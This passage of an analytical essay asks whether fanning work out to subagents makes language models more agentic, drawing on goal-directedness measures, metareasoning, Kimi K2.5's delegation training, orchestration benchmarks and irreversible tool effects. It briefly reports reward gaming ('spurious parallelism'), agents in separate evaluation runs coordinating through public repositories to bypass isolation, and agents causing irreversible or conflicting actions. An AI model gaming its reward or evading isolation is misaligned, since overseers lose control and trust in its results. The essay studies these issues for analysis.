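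The experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two chances swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese switches to the left. It should also switch if q stays at 0.9 and the ice changes so that p is 0.25. If both change, going right is best again. Before any change, a clockwork mouse that always goes right would behave exactly like the real one and get the cheese just as often, but it fails the test because it never switches.

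The same method can distinguish a goal from a means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice.

To test a fan-out, the experimenter could make a project folder read-only and tell the system. A script that always starts three workers to edit files would start them anyway. An orchestrator would have adapted if it had its workers write out their changes for the user to apply. But a single agent could adapt in the same way, so passing the test does not depend on the number of workers.

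The result depends on what the experimenter counts as part of the system. A thermostat fails if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, because it keeps switching as before, but the thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap. A language model's weights also stay fixed while it works, but the model can read about a change and respond to it. Whether that response counts as a new policy or as the old policy applied to new input depends on how we define a policy.

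Counting agents is harder still. The method of Kenton and colleagues assigns all decisions that serve the same utility to one agent. They regard this as a mistake in their example of a human and a helpful robot, and hope to correct it. The method would count an orchestrator and its workers as a single agent if they all served one request, however many workers there were.

### Measuring goal-directedness

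MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They also object that the causal test can give different answers for the same system, depending on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. In their approach, a system is goal-directed towards a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it is pursuing the goal predicts its behaviour. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

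MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and U is a utility function that represents the candidate goal. The sum is over decisions D, where Pa_D is the information available at that decision and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The maximum is over policies π* that each reach some level of expected utility while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. These policies represent pursuit of the goal at different levels of skill. The score is how much better the most accurate of these policies predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

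Suppose a mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal has an expected log-probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

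Two properties of the score matter for fan-out. Its upper limit is Σ log|dom(D)|, which grows with the number of decisions. The score is zero if the decisions cannot affect anything the utility depends on. The table applies both properties to mice that go towards the cheese 80% of the time, assuming each choice is independent and concerns its own piece of cheese.

| Situation | One mouse, one choice | One mouse, ten choices | Ten mice, one choice each |
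|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse can reach the cheese | 0.19 | 1.93 | 1.93 |
| A wall keeps it from the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten mice together score ten times as high as one mouse choosing once, and so does one mouse that chooses ten times, though no mouse has become more interested in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for goal-directed behaviour, and more decisions provide more evidence. Extra mice behind the wall add nothing to the score.

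Messages between workers can raise the score without adding workers. Suppose two workers each check one of two files, and the goal is to cover both. If each picks at random without seeing the other's choice, they succeed half the time and score 0. If the second worker reads the first's choice and takes the other file, they always succeed and score 0.69. But a single agent that checks one file and then the other gets the same gain, because it can read its own earlier choice.

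The score depends on which variables the researcher chooses. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little, because some utility function fits almost any output. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method only in a small grid world, where scores fell towards zero as the policies became more random.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try an option, get feedback on it and discard it. Trying one option doesn't make later ones any better or worse, and only the final choice counts. A control process, such as a guided missile, gets only one path. It has to act on partial feedback, and each action affects which later actions are possible and how good they are.

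Best-of-n and tree search are selection, because a rejected answer has no effect beyond the compute used to produce it. An agent that changes a live database is exercising control. Whether a system with many subagents is doing selection or control depends on where they work. If five subagents each repair their own copy of a program and the orchestrator keeps the best one, the arrangement resembles best-of-n because the other copies can be thrown away. If they share one folder, each subagent's edits change what the others can do. Some actions can't be undone under any arrangement, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

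One process can involve both control and selection. A chess program plays a single real game, which is control, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible games, which is selection. A search with limited resources also involves some control, because it cannot get back the resources used on a wasted trial. An orchestrator without tools is a controller in this narrow sense when it decides which worker to start next. Demski considers the chess program clearly agent-like, but thinks that agent-likeness begins somewhere before explicit search. Plants, for example, achieve complicated goals without any apparent search. If Demski is right, a system can be agentic without sampling or branching.

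A system can also search either in a model of the world or in the world itself. Suppose an agent has to find which of three settings makes a database fastest. It could estimate the speeds from a model of the database, or apply each setting to the live system and time it. Either way, it tries all three and keeps the fastest. Searching in the model doesn't harm users, and the agent can reuse the model for other questions, but the answer is only as accurate as the model. Searching on the live system needs no model, but users experience every bad setting. Timing the settings on a test copy of the database falls between the two.

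One reader of Demski's post argued that people fall back on search when they don't yet know how their actions affect the result. The post instead treats control as the fallback, for when search takes too many resources. The reader's example was heating a bath, where the best method is to turn the heater on when the water is too cold, and nobody needs to search for that rule. Demski replied that both patterns occur, and that search works best with a good model, as in chess. Others noted that natural selection, Demski's example of powerful selection, cannot go back to earlier options and has no separate final output. Another objection was that a model is itself a physical thing in the world, so the distinction between searching in a model and searching in the world may only concern where a system stores its information.

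Demski also has doubts, suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. Despite these objections, it still matters in practice whether a fan-out attempt has effects before the orchestrator accepts it, and whether anyone can undo those effects.

### Separating the number of workers from their features

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that attributing agency always involves four choices: where to draw the system's boundary, which variables to use to find the source of an action, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The boundary of a fan-out, for example, could enclose one worker, the orchestrator or the whole run. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that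 this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. A comparison can avoid much of this dispute by making the same four choices for every case.

The next step is to vary one thing at a time. In one comparison, the experimenter replaces one agent with ten workers and keeps the tools, goals, freedom to act and total compute the same. In the other, the experimenter keeps the ten workers and adds or removes a feature, such as permission to edit files. If the compute view is right, ten workers will pass no test of agency that a single agent with the same features and budget would fail. A test that only the ten workers pass would support the agency view.

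For example, suppose an online shop wrongly rejects some discount codes and its owner wants the fault repaired. Four systems could work on it.

| System | Effect on the shop | Can it discard a bad attempt? | What more workers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples without tools | Only if the owner applies an answer | Yes | More candidate repairs |
| Fan-out without tools | Only if the owner applies an answer | Yes | Separate assignments and merged reports |
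| One agent with tools | Direct, within its permissions | Only if it can undo the change | Nothing, as it works alone |
| Fan-out with tools | Direct, within its permissions | Only if it can undo the change before others build on it | More actions at once, and possible conflicts |

The single agent with tools has greater directness of impact and efficacy than the toolless fan-out because its actions affect the shop without going through the owner. Ten agents with the same tools could do more in an hour, making fifty changes if each can make five. Adding agents without tools still leaves the system unable to make any changes itself.

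A system without tools can still affect the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2 for efficacy because its answers can influence what people think and decide. More workers could also multiply this kind of influence, for example by writing to more people.

The number of agents can also matter in itself, when a goal requires two simultaneous actions or has a deadline that one instance would miss. A fan-out can then affect an outcome that a single agent could not. A faster model would also meet the deadline, so that case is a matter of compute. The need for simultaneous action is a better argument for the agency view, but few of the tasks that people now give to subagents require it, and a single agent can often start two programs at once.

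Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that interaction among fairly simple agents can make the whole system more agentic. Building on the definition by Kenton and colleagues, they attribute functional agency to a system that generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. Each ability comes in degrees. Their position paper draws on biology, psychology and other fields, but it does not compare a team with one agent on the same budget. Their proposal would gain support if, for instance, a group could predict the effects of its actions better than a single agent that reads the same evidence.

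Everyday use of current products can't settle this, because several things often change at once. At the Ultra level of ChatGPT Work, for example, both delegation and reasoning effort change.

### Tests for four candidate features

Four features might make delegation more agentic: choosing its own structure, having access to tools, keeping subgoals over time and acting independently. An experimenter can test for each feature in a single agent and in a fan-out with the same budget. If both have the feature, it does not come from having several workers.

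High task scores are not enough to show that a system is more agentic. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how readily a model uses the capabilities it has, and finds that most models are not fully goal-directed by this standard. Failure is ambiguous too. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, a system may be pursuing a goal but lack the skill to reach it. Experimenters should therefore first check that the system can perform each step a test requires.

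An experimenter can test whether a system chooses its own structure by examining the calls it makes to start workers. The experimenter gives the system some tasks that divide easily and others that don't, without prescribing a division, and records how many workers it starts and what it asks them to do. The experimenter then changes the consequences, for instance by charging more for each worker, and tells the system about the change. If the system adjusts how it divides the work to suit the task and the new price, it is choosing the structure for a reason. For a single agent, the experimenter examines the list of steps it plans instead. Frequent delegation alone is not enough to pass this test, since GPT-5.6 Sol delegated even on easy tasks.

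To test for tool access, the experimenter runs the system twice, once with working tools and once with tools that return realistic replies but change nothing. Comparing the files, databases and outgoing messages from the two runs shows what the system changed directly. Read-only tools need a separate test because they give the system information without changing anything outside it. The experimenter can alter a fact that only the tool can supply and see whether the system's answer changes.

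A subgoal is lasting if the system keeps pursuing it after the reason for it has gone, or takes it up again in a later session. An ordinary run can't show this. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect a final goal only through some intermediate result, behaviour will look at least as goal-directed towards that result as towards the goal. The experimenter therefore has to make the intermediate result irrelevant to the final goal. Suppose an orchestrator asks a worker to speed up a search page for a product launch, and the experimenter then tells the worker that the launch will go ahead without the page. If the worker stops, it was treating the page as a means to the launch. If it carries on, or a new session resumes the job from saved notes, the subgoal is lasting. Notes can also make a subgoal last in a single agent, as they did when GPT-6.1 Sol resumed its work on syntax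 highlighting.

To measure independent action, the experimenter starts the system, withholds all further approvals and instructions from the user, and records the share of the system's attempted changes to the outside world that still go through. In a fan-out, the experimenter should repeat the test with the orchestrator's messages blocked as well, because a worker that needs no permission from the user may still depend on the orchestrator for every step.

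## Does choosing its own division of work make a model more agentic?

Choosing how to divide a task makes a model agentic only in a weak sense, which also covers chess programs and single agents that plan their own steps. The choice is an action, because it uses resources and changes what happens next. But if the subagents have no tools, the choice affects only the cost, the waiting time and the text they return.

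### Computation as a kind of action

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that efficient reasoning already involves acting. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed building AI systems as tools. In Karnofsky's scheme, both tools and agents work out which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows the result to the user, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries out the action.

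Branwen objects on economic grounds that people want a task done rather than instructions for doing it, and that, by Amdahl's law, a human who must approve every step limits how fast the system can run.

The other objection, which applies directly to delegation, is that a program gets more from the same computation if it can choose where to use it, because some parts of a problem need more effort than others. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, which intermediate results to keep, when to use an external memory, and how long to continue. During training, it can also choose which examples to learn from next. Branwen points out that the methods that teach a program to act in the world can also teach it to make these choices, so the best reasoners will become more like agents.

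The essay also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can decline to act, which makes it equal to the tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. The same reasoning applies to an orchestrator, which can always choose not to start any workers. But Branwen's proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. Current orchestrators don't always meet that condition, since GPT-5.6 Sol delegated even on easy tasks.

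The argument shows that choosing computations is useful and resembles acting, but it isn't specific to delegation. One of Branwen's examples is attention, which every transformer uses for every token it writes. By that standard, a model that answers in one word is already choosing its computations, and an orchestrator does more of the same. Karnofsky was concerned about software that carries out its own plans. Branwen replies that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only layers that the algorithm controls to different degrees. Even so, a mistake in a program's own notes can be caught before it affects anyone, while one in a customer's database may not be.

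### How a chess program chooses what to examine

Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do next. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of it in "Principles of Metareasoning" and in their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*. They treat each computation as an action that a reasoner with limited time should choose by its expected value:

value of a computation = expected utility of the best move after it − expected utility of the best move now − cost of the time it takes

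Suppose a chess program estimates a 60% chance of winning with move A and 50% with move B. A deeper look at B has a 20% chance of raising that estimate to 80%, and an 80% chance of lowering it to 42.5%. If the estimate rises, the program switches to B and gains 20 percentage points over A. Otherwise it plays A, as it would have done anyway. The deeper look is therefore worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, and the program should take it if the time spent lowers its chance of winning by less than that.

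*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of part of the book, gives two cases where a computation isn't worth doing. It may take more time than the expected gain justifies, or it may be unable to change the choice. For example, if A is rated at 60% and no result could raise B above that, the program should stop computing and play A. *Application to Problem-Solving Search* (Prasangsit, 1999) summarises how Russell and Wefald use the theory to control a search guided by rough estimates.

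An orchestrator faces a similar decision. Suppose it gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and answer B a 30% chance, and a right answer is worth $10 to the user. It can start workers that each check the question independently and pick an answer.

| Workers | Chance of a right final answer | Value of the workers, before their cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | – |
| One that is right 90% of the time | 90% | $2.00 |
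| Two that are each right 90% of the time | 93.6% | $2.36 |
| One that is right 65% of the time | 70% | $0 |
| Two that are each right 65% of the time | 74.1% | $0.41 |

The second reliable worker adds only 36 cents. A single worker that is right 65% of the time adds nothing, because A stays more likely even if that worker picks B. But if two such workers both pick B, B becomes more likely than A. A rule that values computations one at a time would never start the first of these workers, so it would miss the value of running both. Practical metareasoning systems often have this weakness, and it matters for fan-out because the orchestrator commits to several workers at once.

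When workers have no tools, starting one is a metareasoning decision much like the chess program's. The main difference is that the chess program picks from a fixed set of positions, while the orchestrator, like a single agent writing a chain of thought, can write any instruction. The comparison no longer holds when a worker can edit files or send messages, because starting it may then change the world as well as the orchestrator's beliefs.

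Calculating the value of every possible computation would itself take a lot of computation, so practical systems use rules of thumb or learn from experience which computations are worth doing. Some language models have learned to delegate this way.

### How Kimi K2.5 learned to delegate

The best-documented case is Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a mode called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and instructions, and another that assigns it a task. The orchestrator can start several subagents at once, and each returns a single message.

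The team trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. It ran the subagents on fixed earlier versions of the model and treated their reports as observations, much like search results. Whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents did well, so training everything together would have made it hard to tell whose behaviour to reward. It might also have made training unstable. To save computation, the team began with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

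The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how well the system did the task. On its own, it can lead to what the team calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself and never learns whether delegation would help. The first term, r_parallel, prevents this by rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents. But it creates a new problem, spurious parallelism, where the orchestrator earns the reward by starting many subagents without dividing the task sensibly. The middle term, r_finish, counters this by rewarding completed subtasks.

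Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1 and both weights are 0.2. An orchestrator that succeeds alone earns 1. One that delegates fully and succeeds, with every subtask completed, earns 1.4. One that fails after starting many workers, none of which finish anything, earns 0.2. Trivial subtasks would also earn the completion reward, so r_finish can't fully prevent pointless delegation. The team therefore gradually reduced both weights to zero by the end of training. The orchestrator that worked alone and the one that delegated would then each earn 1, so delegation would increase the reward only if it improved the result or helped the orchestrator finish within its limit.

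The limit is on critical steps, which the team defines by analogy with the critical path. A run consists of stages. In each stage the orchestrator takes some steps of its own, usually one, and may start a group of workers:

critical steps = Σ over stages (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest worker)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start workers that need 8, 10 and 30 steps, then one step to write the answer. The run has 50 steps but only 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the longest job into three jobs of 10 steps each, the total stays at 50 and the critical steps fall to 12. If it instead keeps the long job and adds ten more workers with 10 steps each, the total rises to 150 but the critical steps stay at 32. The measure favors balanced divisions, but it doesn't penalize extra workers that finish before the slowest one.

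The training tasks favoured delegation but did not include instructions to delegate. They included broad searches, long documents and large batches of downloads, which a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
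| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, which requires collecting large amounts of information from many sources, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. The advantage grew as the target score rose. Kimi's announcement also reports an 80% cut in total running time in internal evaluations.

The gains are large, but the comparison doesn't control for total compute. The team limited critical steps in its evaluations too, so a swarm could do far more work in total than a single agent. On BrowseComp, each subagent could take up to 100 steps.

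The BrowseComp baseline was also at a disadvantage, because the single agent failed automatically if it ran out of context. When it could discard its history on reaching a threshold, it scored 74.9%. That change achieved about four fifths of the swarm's 17.8-point gain without delegation. The remaining 3.5 points could come from better use of context, extra compute, or a good division of work.

Kimi's orchestrator learned when to delegate from the results of delegating, which a fixed script can't do. But for part of its training, it was also rewarded for starting workers whether or not they helped, so any tendency to delegate could come partly from that reward.

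*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) calls Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their coding agents delegate, but not whether those agents are trained to coordinate. Zhang divides orchestration into five decisions: when to start a worker, which worker to give a job to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop. As of May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trained the decision to stop. Kimi K2.5 can run up to 100 subagents and its successor K2.6 up to 300, so stopping too late could waste a lot of compute.

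### Four choices for each worker

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, give the orchestrator more to decide. For every worker it specifies four things:

- The instruction states the objective and what counts as success.
- The context is the selected information that the worker will read.
- The tools determine what the worker can do.
- The model determines how capable and expensive the worker is.

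A worker that repairs a program, for example, might get a description of the fault, the relevant error message, a command line and a strong model. The orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish with an answer. After each subtask, it reads a short result, any files the worker produced and any errors, then specifies the next worker. AOrchestra runs its workers one at a time, so the orchestrator chooses how to divide the work but does not fan it out.

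With Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved 80.0% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, on the first attempt. OpenHands, the next best system with that model, solved 66.1%. But with DeepSeek V3.2, AOrchestra solved 76% of the software repair tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, while Mini-SWE, a much simpler agent, solved 84%.

Ruan and colleagues improved the orchestrator in two ways. Training it to imitate expert runs raised its GAIA score by 11.5 points. They also had a separate model read earlier runs, with their scores and costs, and rewrite the orchestrator's instructions. This raised the score by 3 points and lowered the average cost by 18.5%. The system therefore adapted to the cost of its workers, but the separate model did much of the adapting between runs.

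### Orchestration is an uneven skill

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The tasks included downloading the right files from a simulated website, finding the cause of a software failure, and exploring an unknown map for keys and treasure chests. The orchestrators saw only part of each task and could not use tools or answer by themselves. All ten chose their workers from the same pool of models.

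GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, at 50.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.5%. Kimi K2.5 came ninth with 32.8%, despite its special training. This suggests that learning to delegate in one setting may not carry over to another. It doesn't show that the training was useless, because SwarmBench used different software and workers, and its orchestrators could not do any of the work themselves.

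Kimi K2.5 also ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time through parallel work with fewer. Time savings depended on whether the orchestrator avoided needless waiting and repeated work. A language model graded the orchestrators' decisions and consistently gave lower scores for combining the subagents' results than for dividing the task or assigning the parts.

Gao and colleagues compared delegation with older uses of inference-time compute on four of the tasks.

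| Method | Reading many documents | Finding the cause of a failure | Writing long surveys | Wide web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-5-mini agent | 18.2 | 1.0 | 33.4 | 6.3 |
| Best-of-n with GPT-5-mini | 20.7 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 17.7 |
| Vote among the worker models | 34.9 | 0.0 | 36.8 | 26.7 |
| AOrchestra, one worker at a time | 36.0 | 10.7 | 43.6 | 38.6 |
| Agent swarm with parallel workers | 48.8 | 10.0 | 48.2 | 38.7 |

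The two delegating systems beat sampling and voting on all four tasks, but both used GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, a stronger model than any in the sampling baseline. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from delegation and how much from the better model. The last two rows are more informative because they share an orchestrator. Parallel workers clearly improved document reading and somewhat improved writing, but made almost no difference on the other two tasks.

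Gao and colleagues also gave the GPT-5.4 orchestrator notes from earlier runs, which included workflows, practical tips and descriptions of how each worker model had performed. The notes raised its scores by 0.3 to 6.5 points, and the descriptions of the workers helped most. The earlier runs were on SwarmBench itself, so the gains might be smaller on unfamiliar work.

These results concern how well a model delegates. Delegating badly doesn't make a model less agentic if it chose the structure itself, nor does succeeding make it more agentic if it followed a developer's plan.

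### When spawning is part of reasoning

Some systems build delegation into the reasoning process. In adaptive parallel reasoning, a model can write a spawn command in the middle of its chain of thought. The command starts several child threads, each with the text the parent passes to it. A child ends with a join command, which contains the text it returns to the parent. The parent then continues from its own earlier text and the children's messages, without seeing their intermediate work.

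In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (2025), Pan, Li and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 1, 4, 6 and 8 can make 10 as (8 − 6) × (4 + 1). They trained a small model from scratch on examples from a conventional search program, some of which contained spawn and join commands. A comparison model learned to write the whole search in one thread.

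With about 20,000 tokens in total, the spawning model solved 80.1% of the puzzles, while a majority vote over several single-threaded runs solved 66.6%. With fewer than about 4,000 tokens, the spawning model did worse because it used some of them to manage the threads. This is one of the better compute-matched results for delegation, although the advantage came partly from the comparison model's small context window of 4,096 tokens. The examples with spawning could also show longer searches, because no thread had to contain the whole search.

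Pan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve the spawning model. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.4%, and the average number of child threads from 6.1 to 8.2. To test whether the model had learned to divide the puzzles better or only to start more threads, they fixed the number of threads at ten. Accuracy was then 83.2% before the training and 83.3% after it. At least for this small model and one type of puzzle, nearly all the gain came from using more compute rather than from dividing the work better.

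*ThreadWeaver* (2025) describes spawn and join as control actions that a policy can choose alongside ordinary tokens, within a single line of reasoning. "Action" and "policy" are standard terms in reinforcement learning, where even writing a comma is an action, so their use here does not support the view that fan-out gives a model more agency.

Recursive language models apply a similar idea to inputs that are too long to process at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only limited information about the input, such as its length and a short opening passage. It then writes code that searches or splits the input, calls a language model on the pieces and stores the results in other variables. The model receives a short extract of anything the code prints, and it keeps writing code until it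 has stored a final answer.

The code can divide work into more assignments than the orchestrator could practically write one by one. A short loop could make the 499,500 calls needed to compare every pair of lines in a 1,000-line document. Zhang and colleagues tested several depths of recursion. At depth 0, the model can run code but can't call another model. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths, the models it calls can also run code and make further calls. The table shows scores for GPT-5, which called the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

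| Task | GPT-5 directly | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classifying and counting many entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing many pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For questions about code and research across documents, most of the improvement came at depth 0, from giving the model a way to search the text. Delegation added little. It helped more when the model had to interpret nearly every entry, because code alone had to rely on keywords. For a different model, Qwen3-Coder, delegation lowered the score on the code questions from 66% at depth 0 to 44% at depth 3. That model often made programming errors, and deeper recursion gave it more chances to make them.

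Zhang and colleagues present recursion as inference-time scaling and suggest treating recursive runs as a form of reasoning. They also compare it with systems in which a model calls itself as a subagent. Later papers describe it in both ways. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats the whole run as one sequence with a rule for which part the model can see. Each call opens a new frame, and the model reads only that frame until it finishes the subproblem. Only the answer returns to the parent. Sliding windows and summaries of old context are other such rules. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) calls the recursive calls "sub-agents", even though the same model handles the main run and the calls.

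Papers have also described a single system in both ways. *THREAD* (2024) presents child threads as a way of "thinking deeper", while Ruan and colleagues describe the system as spawning subagents. Both descriptions are reasonable, because some of its threads only reason and others act, for instance by searching a shopping site for an item. This difference matters more than the name, since a call that only takes and returns text does the same thing whether a paper calls it a thread, a frame or a subagent.

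### How far choosing the structure counts as agency

Kimi's orchestrator adapted its division of work to the results during training, and AOrchestra's did so when another model rewrote its instructions. Neither case shows that a finished orchestrator would change how it divides work if a user raised the price of each worker, which is what the test for self-chosen structure requires. An orchestrator that passed this test would also meet Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agency, at least for decisions about its own computation.

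A program that schedules jobs in a data centre could meet this test too. Branwen cites a proposal by Jeff Dean of Google to let learned programs decide which jobs should share a machine. If such a program put fewer jobs on each machine when memory ran short, it would be adapting its actions to their effects. It would therefore count as an agent, but a narrow one whose goals concern running times and memory. An orchestrator whose workers have no tools belongs in much the same class, even if its instructions are far more varied.

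On the other measures, letting a model choose its own division of work adds no more agency than a single agent gains by planning its own steps. It doesn't change directness of impact. For example, a recursive language model that makes thousands of calls to analyze a long contract still only returns text to whoever asked.

Choosing the division of work matters more when the model also chooses what each worker is allowed to do. AOrchestra's orchestrator can't run commands itself, but it can give a worker access to a command line, and that decision determines how much of the outside world the system can change.

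## Do tools, lasting subgoals and independent action set subagents apart?

Tools, lasting subgoals and independent action can each make a system more agentic, but a single agent can have all three. Fan-out mainly adds new ways for the work to go wrong. For example, workers can overwrite each other's changes, or an instruction can change on its way from the orchestrator to a worker.

### Effects that outlast a rejected attempt

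A best-of-n system discards the answers it doesn't pick, but a worker with tools may already have sent an email or changed a database by the time the orchestrator rejects its result. This is a good reason to treat fan-out with tools as something other than sampling.

How far the argument applies depends on which actions a system can undo. *POLAR* (2026) explains that in planning theory, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. For example, an agent can restore a deleted line of code from a saved version, but it cannot unsend an email.

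Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) built Atomix, software that sits between agents and their tools and handles each effect according to whether it can be undone or delayed. In their example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight falls through, the agent has to cancel the whole booking. It can get a refund on the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't take back the email. Atomix therefore makes the reservations immediately and cancels them if the plan fails, but it holds the email until the whole booking is final. It can also hold back other effects, such as changes to local files, and discard them if they aren't needed.

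To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues ran each method 500 times in situations where the email should not go out, such as when a tool had failed or the system had chosen a different plan.

| How the system handles a failed or rejected plan | Emails sent wrongly, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo the completed steps afterwards | 400 |
| Return to a saved checkpoint and try again | 200 |
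| Atomix, holding the email until the plan is final | 0 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong class | 300 |

Software can thus make many actions as easy to discard as a losing sample if a developer has classified the tools correctly, but it can't help once an irreversible action has gone through. If a plan ends with two such actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say no software above the tools can prevent this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

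### Ten workers on one codebase

Suppose ten workers each try to repair the online shop that wrongly rejects some discount codes. The repair involves two files, one that stores the codes and one that checks them at checkout. It works if both files use capitals or if both use lower case. Each worker picks one of these two designs at random and implements it correctly in both files.

If the workers share one folder, later versions replace earlier ones. If each file's final version is equally likely to come from any of the ten workers, independently of the other file, the two files come from different workers 90% of the time. Half of those pairs mix the two designs, so the shop ends up with mismatched files 45% of the time, even though all ten repairs were correct.

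If each worker has its own copy of the code, the two files in each copy always match, and the orchestrator can test all ten copies, keep one and delete the rest. Even if each repair has only a 60% chance of being right, a perfect test will find at least one working copy 99.99% of the time. This is best-of-ten sampling, applied to copies of the code instead of answers. In the terms of *Selection vs Control*, isolating the workers has turned control back into selection. The shop changes only when someone installs the chosen copy, and a single agent could do that.

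Isolation works only for effects that stay inside the copy. If each of the ten workers tests its repair by placing a real order in the live shop, the warehouse receives ten orders, whichever copy is chosen. Workers may also find a way around the separation. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents in separate evaluation runs coordinated through public code repositories.

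Isolation also helps less when the orchestrator wants to keep all the results, such as when each worker builds a different part. Separate copies then only postpone any conflict until the merge. Anthropic had this problem on a project where parallel agents had to get existing programs to compile. The agents worked well while each could take a different failing test or small program. When they moved on to the Linux kernel, which is one large task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

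Newer models merge their agents' work better, partly because the agents avoid working on the same files. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, Anthropic describes swarms of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared repository. In the largest swarms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes but mostly kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. All the swarms produced bad games, and telling the agents to form particular teams or obey a chief executive made little difference.

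### One agent can leave the same traces

A system with only one agent can still cause irreversible effects. To save time, some software guesses an agent's next tool call and runs it before the agent confirms it. A wrong guess can then have an effect that can't be undone. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulated streams of 400 calls, and running every guess that looked good enough caused 124 wrong irreversible actions. Holding back guessed calls to tools that their developers had marked as having side effects reduced this to zero.

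Tool failures cause similar trouble when steps run one after another. Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail in a retail customer service test where most of the work ran in sequence. With Atomix, the agent completed 57% of tasks without leaving duplicate or half-finished effects. It did about as well by returning to a checkpoint, at 53%, but completed at most 7% with the other methods.

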